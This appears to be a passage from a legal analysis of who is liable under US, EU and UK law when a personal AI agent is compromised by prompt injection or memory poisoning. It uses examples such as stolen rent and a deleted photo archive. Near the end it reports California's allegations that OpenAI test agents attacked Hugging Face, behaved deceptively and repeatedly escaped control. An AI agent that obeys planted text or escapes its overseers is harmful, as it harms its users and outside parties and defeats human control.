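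The photo archive raises the question of whether data is property. New York's highest court held in *Thyroff v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance* (2007) that a person can sue for the wrongful taking of electronic records as they can for paper ones. But a federal appeals court held in *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003) that computer data was not tangible property under an insurance policy. Neither case concerned a defective product, so the question remains open in most states. A court that has accepted intangible software as a product would have difficulty ruling that photo files are too intangible to be damaged.

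A user who wins that argument may still recover little. Family photos have no market price, and courts usually exclude sentimental value from damages. If a recovery company could restore the files for $800, its bill would be the easiest loss to prove. If the vendor also hosted the archive, it could argue that the photos were part of its service and that nothing else was damaged.

### Crime, Section 230 and free speech as defences

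The vendor will argue that the thief caused the loss. A third party's crime can break the legal link between a defect and a loss, but usually not when the risk of that crime is what makes the design unsafe. The maker of a defective lock, for example, cannot escape liability by blaming the burglar. In *Doe v. Lyft*, the product claim went ahead even though the immediate cause of the harm was a sexual assault by the driver and an accomplice.

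OpenAI's defence in the Florida State cases suggests possible limits on a vendor's liability. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A compromised agent is different because the criminal attacks the product itself, through a weakness the vendor has publicly described. Even if the vendor remains liable, the court may have to divide responsibility between the vendor and the criminal.

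Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It would probably protect a website whose comment section carried the hidden text, as long as the website's operator did not help write it. The vendor could try the same defence, since the false account number also came from someone else.

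In ordinary chatbot cases, plaintiffs answer that the company's own system created the harmful words. According to Rinkerman, the complaint in *Joshi v. OpenAI*, one of the Florida State cases, includes this argument before OpenAI has raised the defence. The rent victim would need a different answer, because the account number came from someone else, and could draw one from *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). In that case, a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged fast driving, because they were suing Snap as a designer, not a publisher. The rent victim likewise objects to an agent that turned a stranger's text into a payment, not to the publication of the text.

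Free speech is a weaker defence to the rent claim than to the others. The First Amendment protects expression, and sending money to the wrong account expresses nothing, whereas advice about a safe dose is at least given in words. The judge in *Garcia* was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output was speech. The free-speech group FIRE, on its page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls that analysis cursory, and Goldman thinks it is plainly wrong. If higher courts agree with them, vendors will have a better defence against claims over bad advice, but this should have little effect on claims over payments and deletions.

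### Proposals to rewrite the rules

A bill in Congress would remove most of these obstacles. Under the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, AI systems would count as products and users could sue developers in federal court. The definition of a developer includes anyone who designs or codes an AI system, so it would cover most agent vendors. The change to the kinds of loss would matter most to the rent victim:

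| Variant | Strict product liability in most states today | Harm under the AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | Economic loss rule probably bars the claim | Financial injury |
| Tax file | Economic loss rule probably bars the claim | Financial or reputational injury, if any follows |
| Photo archive | Depends on whether files count as property | Property damage or financial injury |
| Medicine dose | Possible if the agent is a defective product | Physical injury |

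The bill would make vendors pay for only some losses. A user claiming careless design would have to show a reasonable alternative design, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. A separate provision would make developers strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product, even if they took all possible care. Courts could also infer a defect without proof of a specific one when defects ordinarily cause that kind of incident. That would help a user who cannot find the web page that planted the memory, although the vendor would reply that thieves cause such losses too.

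The bill would also make unenforceable any terms that waive rights, rule out a court or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability. A $240 cap on a $2,400 theft would be hard to defend under that rule. Under the numbered text of the same bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), users would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. The law would also apply to losses that occurred before it passed.

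The bill's prospects are poor for now. The latest action listed on Modern Action's tracking page, *Contact Congress about S. 2937*, is its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Newer proposals focus on agents that attack other people's systems. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, October 1, 2026). Hawley planned to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). Recklessness is harder to prove than a defect, and a user whose compromised agent harmed someone else could become a defendant. At a hearing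 on the issue, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. A House Democrat has also circulated a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

State lawmakers have tried both to expand and to limit liability for harm caused by AI. California bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy. A 2025 Rhode Island bill would have made developers liable for some injuries to non-users, but it would not have helped a user harmed by their own agent. A California bill from the same year would have given developers certified by a private standards body some protection from injury and property claims. Neither bill passed that year. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a narrower one based mainly on notices.

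The federal government has tried to override state AI laws, though not yet by statute. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes the attempts. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge such laws in court. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state law.

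Congress has that power but has not agreed on how to use it. A Senate draft would have created a duty of care for AI companies and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The bipartisan Senate talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan began with a draft that would have suspended state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

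Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep laws more protective than the federal bill. Because the bill also preserves generally applicable law, an ordinary product liability claim over a compromised agent should survive it. The exact wording would still matter, because in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court read a federal ban on additional state "requirements" for medical devices as covering tort duties.

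## Product liability in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines software as a product, while American courts still disagree about whether it is one. The directive replaces a 1985 law and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. It applies to products that reach the EU market after December 8, 2026. The original text had December 9, which would have left products released on that day under neither law. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

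A user who is injured or loses a photo archive has a much better claim under the directive than in most American states. The directive offers little to a user whose rent money is stolen, because it does not list stolen money as compensable damage.

### Software, information and the companies behind an agent

Software counts as a product whether it runs on the user's phone or the vendor's servers, and whether or not the user pays for it. A vendor in Europe would therefore gain little from the Hangzhou court's view that an AI app's output is a service.

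Information is not a product, however, which could weaken the claim of the user who received the wrong medicine dose. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), a newspaper column advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A vendor could argue that its agent's answer is like that column. The user could respond, as in the American mushroom-guide dispute, by blaming the way the agent stores medical facts.

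The manufacturer is the company that develops the product or sells it under its own name. A phone company that puts its brand on someone else's agent is therefore liable as if it had built the agent. A separate model developer is liable as the maker of a component if the model made the agent defective, but not if the defect came from the agent's design. To argue that the design was at fault, the developer could cite Dash and colleagues, who found that OpenClaw and Hermes stored false facts at very different rates while running on the same model. The agent's manufacturer can't escape liability by blaming the model, because it is liable for the components it builds in. When both companies are liable, the user can claim the full amount from either.

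The vendor is also responsible for add-ons that it supplies, authorises or presents as part of the agent. It is not responsible for an add-on merely because it made connecting it technically possible. A vendor would probably be liable for an add-on it had approved for its own store, but not for one that the user found elsewhere.

Many vendors are American, and when a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the user can also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

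### When an agent is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The individual user's expectations do not matter. Unlike in some American states, the user does not have to propose a better design. The existence of a better product does not prove a defect by itself, so a Hermes user could cite OpenClaw's lower storage rate only as one piece of evidence.

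Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's ability to keep learning after release. According to the directive's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. This makes it hard for a vendor to argue that the agent was sound when the user signed up and only picked up false information later.

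Warnings also protect vendors less than they do in the United States, because under the recitals a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The vendor could still argue that years of publicity about prompt injection have lowered the level of safety the public is entitled to expect.

No court has said how often an agent may fail before it counts as defective, or whether even Astra's low failure rate in OpenAI's tests would be acceptable. The answer may depend on the agent's task. Under the recitals, safety expectations should be especially high for products such as life-sustaining medical devices, and an agent that sets medicine doses is closer to such a device than an agent that sorts photos is.

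One user's successful claim could help others. A court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective, and users on the same version of an agent usually run the same memory code.

### Defences against a claim

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product's release. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software under its control, including updates, or from a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, itself or through another company. The vendor of a cloud-based agent can normally do so every day, so the defence will rarely help it. The directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates, but a vendor that does not fix a dangerous weakness may be liable for the resulting damage.

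Manufacturers also have a state-of-science defence, which the limits on missing updates do not affect. The manufacturer must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was on sale or under the manufacturer's control. This defence looks weak for prompt injection, because vendors have warned about it for years, and being unable to fix a discoverable defect is not enough. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English judge applying the 1985 directive's rules held blood suppliers liable for infecting patients with hepatitis C, although no test could then identify the infected bags. The defence failed because the suppliers knew that some bags were infected. A vendor that says prompt injection may never be fully solved is in a similar position, unless it can point to a new kind of attack that no expert could have discovered.

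Under Article 13, a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability when a defect also contributed to the damage. The recitals give the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity weakness. The manufacturer must pay the user in full and can then try to recover the money from the attacker. The user still has to prove that the agent was defective, and a successful attack alone does not prove this. The user's own carelessness can reduce the award, for example if they ignore a security update for an agent running on their home computer.

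Article 15 prevents companies from limiting this liability by contract, and national law cannot cap it. A clause that limits a subscriber's claim to a year's fees would have no effect on a claim for a serious injury.

### Which losses count

The directive compensates only three kinds of damage: death or personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data.

If the agent was defective, the user who took the wrong dose can claim medical costs and lost income, as well as compensation for pain and suffering if national law provides it.

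The photo archive fits the third category, so the American dispute over whether files are property does not arise. If a recovery company charges €800 to restore the photos, the vendor must pay the bill. A user with a free backup has probably lost nothing that the directive compensates. National law decides whether the user can recover anything for sentimental value. The data must also have had no professional use, so a wedding photographer who kept clients' pictures in the same archive might not be able to claim for them. The rule for physical property is broader and covers a laptop used for both work and leisure.

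The directive does not cover the leak of the tax file itself. Its recitals distinguish data leaks from the destruction of data, and privacy infringements do not trigger liability by themselves. The user still has a separate claim under data protection law. If the leak caused a medically recognised psychological illness, the user could argue that this was a personal injury under the directive.

Stolen rent is pure economic loss, which the recitals also exclude. However, the directive covers all material losses that result from the types of damage it lists, and these include corruption of private data. If the attack overwrote the landlord's real account number in the agent's memory, the user could argue that this corrupted their data and caused them to lose the rent. A court might well reject this argument as a way around the exclusion, especially if the agent only added a false entry beside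 the correct one.

### How users can get evidence

The user has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but much of the evidence is on the vendor's servers. Once the user has presented the court with enough facts to make the claim plausible, Article 9 requires the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. For the deleted archive, this could include the log that shows when the agent stored and retrieved the belief that the photos were a spare copy. The vendor may have to compile the records into a new document, and the court can order it to present them in an understandable form. Requests must be necessary and proportionate, and courts can protect trade secrets. The vendor can also ask for evidence from the user, such as the browsing history.

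Article 10 then tells courts when to presume what the user cannot prove:

| What happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The vendor failed to disclose relevant evidence | The agent was defective |
| The agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The agent was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal use | The agent was defective |
| The agent was defective, and such a defect typically causes this kind of damage | The defect caused the damage |
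| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever of these the user showed to be likely |

The vendor can rebut every presumption. It would argue that a compromised agent did not obviously malfunction, because the software ran as designed. The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction, but an agent that deletes a family archive on a stranger's instruction is harder to classify.

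The presumption for difficult cases is likely to matter more. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of technical complexity, and a user can show that proof is excessively difficult without explaining how the AI system works. But the user must still show that a defect was likely, and an unexplained deletion could also come from a badly worded request.

A user has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. This helps the user when a planted memory stays dormant for months. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product's release.

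The rent victim can use these rules only if the lost money qualifies as damage under the directive. A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped by making claims based on fault easier to prove, including through a presumption that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. National law would still have decided which losses counted, and French tort law compensates pure economic loss more readily than German law does. In February 2025 the Commission said it expected no agreement on the proposal, and it withdrew the proposal later that year.

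### Security standards from the Cyber Resilience Act

The presumption about mandatory safety rules will become more useful as the Cyber Resilience Act takes effect. This 2024 EU regulation sets security requirements for hardware and software, and most of them apply from December 11, 2027. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the authorities since September 11, 2026.

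Two of the requirements bear closely on memory poisoning. Where the product's risk assessment makes them relevant, the manufacturer must protect stored data from changes the user has not authorised, and the product must record relevant internal activity, including changes to data. An agent that saves a stranger's text as a medical fact, without checking it or logging the change, could breach both requirements. If an injured user proved such a breach, a court would presume that the agent was defective unless the vendor rebutted the presumption.

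The vendor would reply that the user authorised the agent to save memories. But the user did not authorise a stranger to write them, so the outcome of the dispute would depend on how specific the user's permission had to be.

The act applies to an app that the user installs and to the vendor's remote servers that the app needs. An agent that users reach only through a website may fall outside the act, although the product liability directive still covers that agent.

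### Open-source agents

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Volunteers who publish an agent's code in a public repository are therefore not liable under it when a user downloads the code and loses a photo archive. According to the recitals, the exemption is meant to avoid hampering research and innovation.

An open-source licence does not by itself exempt software from product liability. A company acts commercially if it charges for the software, or supplies it in exchange for personal data that it uses for more than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. If a company builds volunteers' code into its own paid agent, the company, not the volunteers, is liable for defects in that code.

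OpenClaw's MIT License therefore does not settle who is liable. A user who gets OpenClaw from a company that hosts it for a monthly fee could sue that company. A user who installs the free version and connects it to a commercial model could sue the model developer, but would have to show that the model itself was defective. If the weakness lay in how the free software handled memory, that user might have no one to sue under the directive. The attacker is not a manufacturer, so a claim against them would have to be an ordinary tort claim.

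### Agents released before December 9, 2026

The 1985 directive still governs most personal agents now in use because they reached the market before the new rules apply. It does not list damage to data as compensable, and it excludes property damage below €500. Whether it covers standalone software has long been disputed.

An update can bring an older agent under the new rules if it amounts to a "substantial modification". Under the recitals, the modified agent then counts as a new product, released when the change took effect. Product safety law may define which changes are substantial. Otherwise, a change must meet two conditions:

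- It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Suppose a vendor released a chatbot with memory in 2025 and, in January 2027, gave it the ability to delete files. That ability creates a new hazard, so the agent would probably come under the new directive unless the vendor had planned for it from the start. A routine security patch would not bring the agent under the directive. Replacing the underlying model is a harder case, because vendors do it often and could say that they foresaw it.

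The recitals also mention substantial modification through an AI system's "continuous learning". A user could argue that months of stored memories had changed the agent, but the vendor designed it to save memories.

It is also unclear whether an unchanged cloud service that opened in 2025 counts as a 2025 or a 2027 product for someone who subscribes in 2027. EU product law normally treats each physical item as reaching the market separately, so a toaster first sold in 2027 is a 2027 product even if the model is old. A cloud service has no separate copies that can be dated this way. Frequent updates may make the question less important over time, but the answer could decide many of the earliest cases.

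### Which countries have adopted the rules

EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws. Of these, Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were furthest along and expected to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven had taken early steps, including France and Ireland. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

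A country's delay in implementing the directive can affect a user's claim, because people generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *Faccini Dori* (1994). If Spain missed the deadline, a Spanish user would have to sue the vendor under existing Spanish law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows. The user might also be able to claim compensation from the Spanish state for failing to implement the directive, but this would be slow for a loss as small as the cost of restoring some photos.

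National laws must offer nearly the same protection. They may differ, for example, on whether to allow a defence based on the state of scientific knowledge, which Finland will continue to exclude. Reed Smith found that Finland and Sweden had proposed less demanding wording for the presumption in difficult cases. The directive does not expressly allow that variation, so a vendor could challenge it.

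### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still uses Part I of the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the EU's 1985 directive. The act makes producers strictly liable for death, personal injury and damage of more than £275 to private property. A product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. Producers cannot exclude this liability by contract.

The main obstacle for a user is that the act covers only goods and electricity. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, concluded that strict liability typically applies only when AI is part of a physical product, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*. A patient injured by a pill dispenser with a built-in agent could therefore use the act, but a patient who got the same wrong dose from an app probably could not. The app user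 would generally have to prove negligence or breach of contract under the common law, which the taskforce regards as flexible enough to deal with AI harms, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*.

English courts have also differed on how to judge defects. The judge in the hepatitis case refused to consider whether the suppliers could have avoided the risk. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), which concerned a broken hip implant, another judge held that courts could weigh a product's risks against its benefits. That approach would let a vendor defend its memory design much as it would under the American risk-utility test.

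The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, is reviewing the act. The commission's terms of reference for the review, *Product Liability* (2025), call the act "no longer fit for purpose". The commission opened a consultation on October 8, 2026. Its main provisional proposals, listed on its *Product liability* project page, would extend the act to software and AI systems, compensate people for destroyed data and allow courts to presume a defect in exceptionally difficult cases.

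| Variant | New EU directive | 1987 Act today | Law Commission's main proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | Probably not covered | Not covered | No proposal to cover stolen money |
| Tax file | Not covered unless it causes a recognised illness | Leak itself not covered | New rules for psychiatric harm only |
| Photo archive | Covered if the data had no professional use | Probably not covered | Destroyed data covered |
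| Medicine dose | Covered if the software was defective | Probably covered only if the agent is part of a physical product | Software and AI systems covered |

The consultation closes on January 14, 2027, and the commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027. Parliament would then have to pass a law, so British users may wait several years for rights similar to those in the EU.

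Northern Ireland is different because some EU product rules still apply there after Brexit. According to CMS's *Transposition Time*, it must implement the new directive by the same December deadline as the EU countries. A user in Belfast could therefore have a strict liability claim for a deleted photo archive, while a user in Liverpool with the same agent and loss would not.

The British government may go further than the Law Commission on cybersecurity. In the budget of October 28, 2026, it promised to consult in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit" (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*). Ministers have not said whether they want to let victims sue software companies, impose security duties that regulators would enforce, or both.

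## Negligence by the vendor and carelessness by the user

A British user who takes a wrong dose on an app's advice will usually have to prove negligence, because strict liability in Britain covers only goods. An American user must do the same if the court decides the agent is not a product. Each must show that the vendor owed them a duty, was careless, and caused a loss that the law compensates. The vendor will usually reply that an attacker caused the harm and that the user was careless. The vendor's liability cap also applies to negligence claims unless a court sets it aside.

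### When a company must guard against a stranger's crime

People generally have no duty to protect others from criminals. American courts make exceptions when the defendant's own conduct created the opportunity for the crime, or when the defendant has a special relationship with the victim, as a landlord has with tenants. Both exceptions have helped victims of data breaches, in which a company's weak security lets a stranger get at its staff's or customers' data.

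In *Dittman v. UPMC*, a medical centre had required its employees to hand over tax forms, bank details and Social Security numbers. The employees alleged that it then stored this information on an internet-connected system without proper encryption, firewalls or login checks. UPMC argued that it had merely held the records and that criminals had created the danger. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that collecting and storing the data in this way was itself risky conduct, so UPMC had to take reasonable care.

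The lower courts had dismissed the claim for reasons that an agent vendor would probably repeat. The trial judge feared hundreds of thousands of lawsuits and saw no accepted standard of care for protecting data. An intermediate appeals court saw no need to make employers spend more on security when nothing could prevent all breaches. Vendors say much the same about prompt injection. A dissenting judge answered that a duty can be worthwhile even if it doesn't prevent all harm, and the state's supreme court then sided with the employees.

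In *Ramirez v. The Paradies Shops, LLC* (2023), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied Georgia law to a company that runs airport shops. Carlos Ramirez had left his job in 2014, and Paradies later acquired his former employer and its records. In October 2020 hackers took files that included his Social Security number, and someone then claimed unemployment benefits in his name in two states. Although Georgia recognises no duty to protect the whole world from unreasonable risks, the court found that Paradies had a special relationship with its current and former employees, and that leaving more than 76,000 people's unencrypted records accessible from the internet was dangerous.

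Unlike employees, who have to give their employer this information, users choose whether to use a personal agent. That difference may not matter in Georgia. Patients choose their clinic much as users choose their agent, and in October 2025 the state's court of appeals revived a claim against a medical practice over a breach that affected more than 79,000 patients and employees (Bloomberg Law, *Atlanta Urology Practice Data Breach Suit Gets Revived on Appeal*, 2025). The court followed *Ramirez* and relied on the allegations that medical identity theft was a growing crime and that the practice knew of the risk (Berlinger and Cole, *Emerging issues in data breach litigation*, 2025).

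Oregon courts demand more of plaintiffs who have lost only money, requiring them to show a duty beyond ordinary care. In *Eldred v. Oregon Anesthesiology Group* (2026), the Oregon Court of Appeals ruled against Parke Eldred, a patient whose debit account details hackers had allegedly stolen from a medical practice and used to buy things. The hackers got in through a weakness in another company's firewall and reached the data of at least 750,000 other patients. The court held that neither the foreseeability of the theft nor the data security statutes Eldred cited created such a duty.

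Under the Oregon test, that stronger duty exists when someone has authorised another to "exercise independent judgment" on their behalf and in their interests. Eldred's relationship with the practice did not meet this test, but a user's relationship with the vendor of a personal agent might, because the agent decides how to spend the user's money. The vendor would answer that the user gave this authority to software, not to a company, and that its terms accept no such duty. The user's argument is untested, but the user who took the wrong dose would not need it, because Oregon requires the stronger duty only for purely financial losses.

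An agent vendor is also more involved in the harm than any of these defendants. UPMC held records that hackers stole, whereas the vendor's own software reads the stranger's text, saves it and sends the money. That makes it harder for the vendor to deny that it helped create the risk.

In these rulings, the courts decided only whether the claims could go ahead if the allegations were true. They did not find that any company had been careless, and the Eleventh Circuit warned that Ramirez might find the next stage harder.

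English courts have been less receptive. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), a customer sued an electronics retailer after hackers attacked its systems. The High Court struck out the negligence claim, partly because data protection law already set out the retailer's duties and partly because negligence law does not compensate distress alone. The user whose tax file leaked would face the same objections. The physically injured user has a better claim, since English courts readily accept a duty not to cause physical injury through one's own conduct.

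### What reasonable care requires

The best-known American test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). The barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that people should take a precaution when its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. The court held that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours in a crowded wartime harbour.

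Judges rarely read this formula to jurors. They usually tell jurors to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done. But lawyers still argue about its three factors: how likely the harm was, how bad it could have been, and how much trouble it would have been to prevent.

The user has to apply the test to a particular precaution, not to the vendor's security as a whole. Suppose the precaution is that the agent must ask the user before paying a new account. The burden (B) is some programming work and occasionally a few seconds of the user's time, while the loss (L) could be a month's rent or more. Strict source labels are a greater burden because they make the agent much less useful. A jury could therefore find a vendor negligent for leaving out the question but not for leaving out the labels.

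The required level of care also rises with the possible loss. A vendor may reasonably let an agent order printer paper without a second check, but not change a medicine dose. The photo archive is harder to fit into the formula, because L excludes sentimental value if the court does not count it.

A vendor might argue that its competitors take no more care than it does. Hand rejected a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), after two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. The owners said that most tugs did without radios, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models in testing, or on written instructions to restrain them, according to testimony to Congress reported in CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI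 agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). If a court applied the same reasoning to a company that did this with its personal agents, the company could not prove it had taken enough care merely by showing that the practice was common.

Failing to follow published advice is evidence of carelessness. Ramirez cited recommendations from the US government and Microsoft that Paradies had allegedly not followed. A user harmed by an agent could cite the widely used lists of software weaknesses from OWASP, a non-profit organisation. OWASP ranks prompt injection first among the risks of applications built on language models, and its list for agents includes memory poisoning. These lists are not law, and a vendor may have good reasons for a different design, but it would have to explain them.

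Published attack research can raise the standard of care. Courts expect a specialist company to keep up with its field, and an agent vendor can change its product after release. A vendor that launched an agent before researchers had tested memory defences may have acted reasonably then, but using the same design a year later could be careless.

Specific warnings are more damaging to a vendor than general research. teiss' *Washington appeals court rules health agency could be liable for 2021 cyberattack* describes a public health agency that had been warned but had not effectively strengthened its security before hackers got in. The court held that the agency owed its clients reasonable care in collecting and storing their information. A vendor would be in a similar position if a researcher showed it a working attack on its agent's memory and the vendor changed nothing.

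### Published failure rates and California's suit against OpenAI

Either side could use a vendor's own security figures. OpenAI reports that about 0.2% of injection attacks succeeded in its tests of Astra. A user could argue that the company knew some attacks would succeed and gave the agent access to people's accounts anyway. OpenAI could answer that a careful company tests its product, reports the failures and reduces them. It could add that companies will stop publishing such figures if courts treat them as admissions of negligence.

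Under American evidence law, a plaintiff generally cannot use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the defendant had been careless. But this rule does not cover test results that a company published before the accident.

A vendor probably gains more than it loses by publishing its test results. In *Ramirez*, the court inferred from industry warnings and Paradies's size that the company could have foreseen a cyberattack, without any evidence of what its managers knew. A vendor that published nothing would face the same inference and would have no tests to show that it had been careful. The results hurt a vendor most when it fails to act on them, for example if its tests show that false account numbers often get into memory and it still lets the agent pay new accounts without asking the user.

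In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents allegedly attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, taking 17,600 actions over two and a half days during testing, according to PYMNTS. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), announced on November 16, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", noting that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The state alleges that the company knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, deliberately left out of its experiments the safeguards it puts in its public models, and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. According to the state, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

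These are allegations, and the case differs from the rent example. The victims were outsiders rather than the agents' users. No attacker had planted the agents' goals either, so OpenAI has no thief to blame, unlike the vendor in the rent example.

California also sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, so a win for the state would not settle what reasonable care requires of a vendor. Florida's suit against OpenAI includes a negligence claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026), but it concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, especially children, with no attacker involved.

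A user could still use part of California's argument. If a vendor made its agent ask business customers for approval before paying new accounts but left that safeguard out of the consumer version, the user could argue that the vendor knew about the danger and how to guard against it.

### When the thief's crime breaks the chain

The user must show that reasonable care by the vendor would have prevented the loss. Even then, the vendor can argue that the thief's crime was a superseding cause, a later act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability.

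As with defective products, American courts usually reject this defence when the crime was foreseeable. In *Dittman*, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court applied the rule that a crime supersedes the defendant's carelessness unless the defendant knew or should have known that it was creating an opportunity that a criminal might take. UPMC argued that a crime is not foreseeable merely because someone could have imagined it. The court agreed, but found that poorly protected records could attract the kind of theft that took place.

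The court relied on its earlier decision in *Ford v. Jeffries* (1977), in which a fire at a dilapidated property damaged the house next door. It held in that case that the owner could be liable even if a stranger started the fire, because the property's condition invited such acts. The House of Lords reached the opposite result in *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), a Scottish case in which vandals started a fire in an empty cinema that spread to neighbouring buildings. The cinema's owner had not known that intruders had been breaking in and trying to start fires.

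An agent vendor is closer to an owner who knows about the break-ins. Vendors have warned that prompt injection can make an agent send money, and the thief in the rent example used it that way. The three weeks between the web page and the payment do little for the vendor's defence, because the agent's memory is meant to keep information for later. The vendor would have a better defence if the attack were of a new kind that no specialist could reasonably have anticipated.

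The vendor would also have a good defence if its mistake did not cause the loss. Suppose a thief takes over the landlord's real email account and sends new bank details. The agent shows them to the user, who approves the change. The vendor may have been careless in failing to label text from web pages, but that failure did not cause this loss.

Yao sees a wider problem, because the developer of a language model cannot predict which mistake it will make. Anat Lior argues that courts can treat AI failures as foreseeable in general even if nobody could have foreseen the specific one. Yao accepts that this helps to establish a duty of care but thinks it leaves open how courts should divide the blame. Foreseeability is less of a problem for a compromised agent than for one that goes wrong by itself, since the attacker chooses the mistake and vendors have described the method of attack.

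### When a leak counts as damage

The stolen rent and the medical bills are plainly losses, but a leaked tax file may not count as one until someone misuses it. In April 2026 a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a claim over a breach at a cryptocurrency ATM operator because the risk of identity theft was too speculative, according to Orrick's *Court rules ‘speculative’ identity theft risk insufficient for standing* (2026). The breach had affected about 26,000 people. Yet Georgia's supreme court had accepted in 2019 that an imminent and substantial risk of identity theft can be an injury. The result can therefore depend on whether the case is in state or federal court.

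A Massachusetts appeals court rejected a former employee's claim over the exposure of his data because he had suffered distress but no financial or similar loss. In *“Cognizable damage” required for data breach claims, MA appeals court says*, Constangy, the law firm that represented the employer, contrasts this ruling with a federal case in which the victim could sue because someone had used stolen data to file a false tax return. The same kind of misuse would greatly strengthen a claim over the leaked tax file.

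### The user's own carelessness

In *Carroll Towing*, the barge's owner sought compensation, and the court reduced the award because the attendant had been absent. Most American states now reduce a careless plaintiff's damages in a similar way, under a rule called comparative fault. The details vary between states, and these differences can change the award by more than the reduction itself.

The table shows what a user with $60,000 in medical bills and lost wages would recover if a jury assigned the rest of the fault to the vendor.

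| Rule | Where it applies | User 25% at fault | User 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages fall by the user's share of the fault | California, New York and some other states | $45,000 | $24,000 |
| The same, but a user with most of the fault gets nothing | Most states | $45,000 | $0 |
| Any fault by the user defeats the claim | A few states, including Virginia and Maryland | $0 | $0 |

British courts reduce damages by whatever share they consider just, under a 1945 statute.

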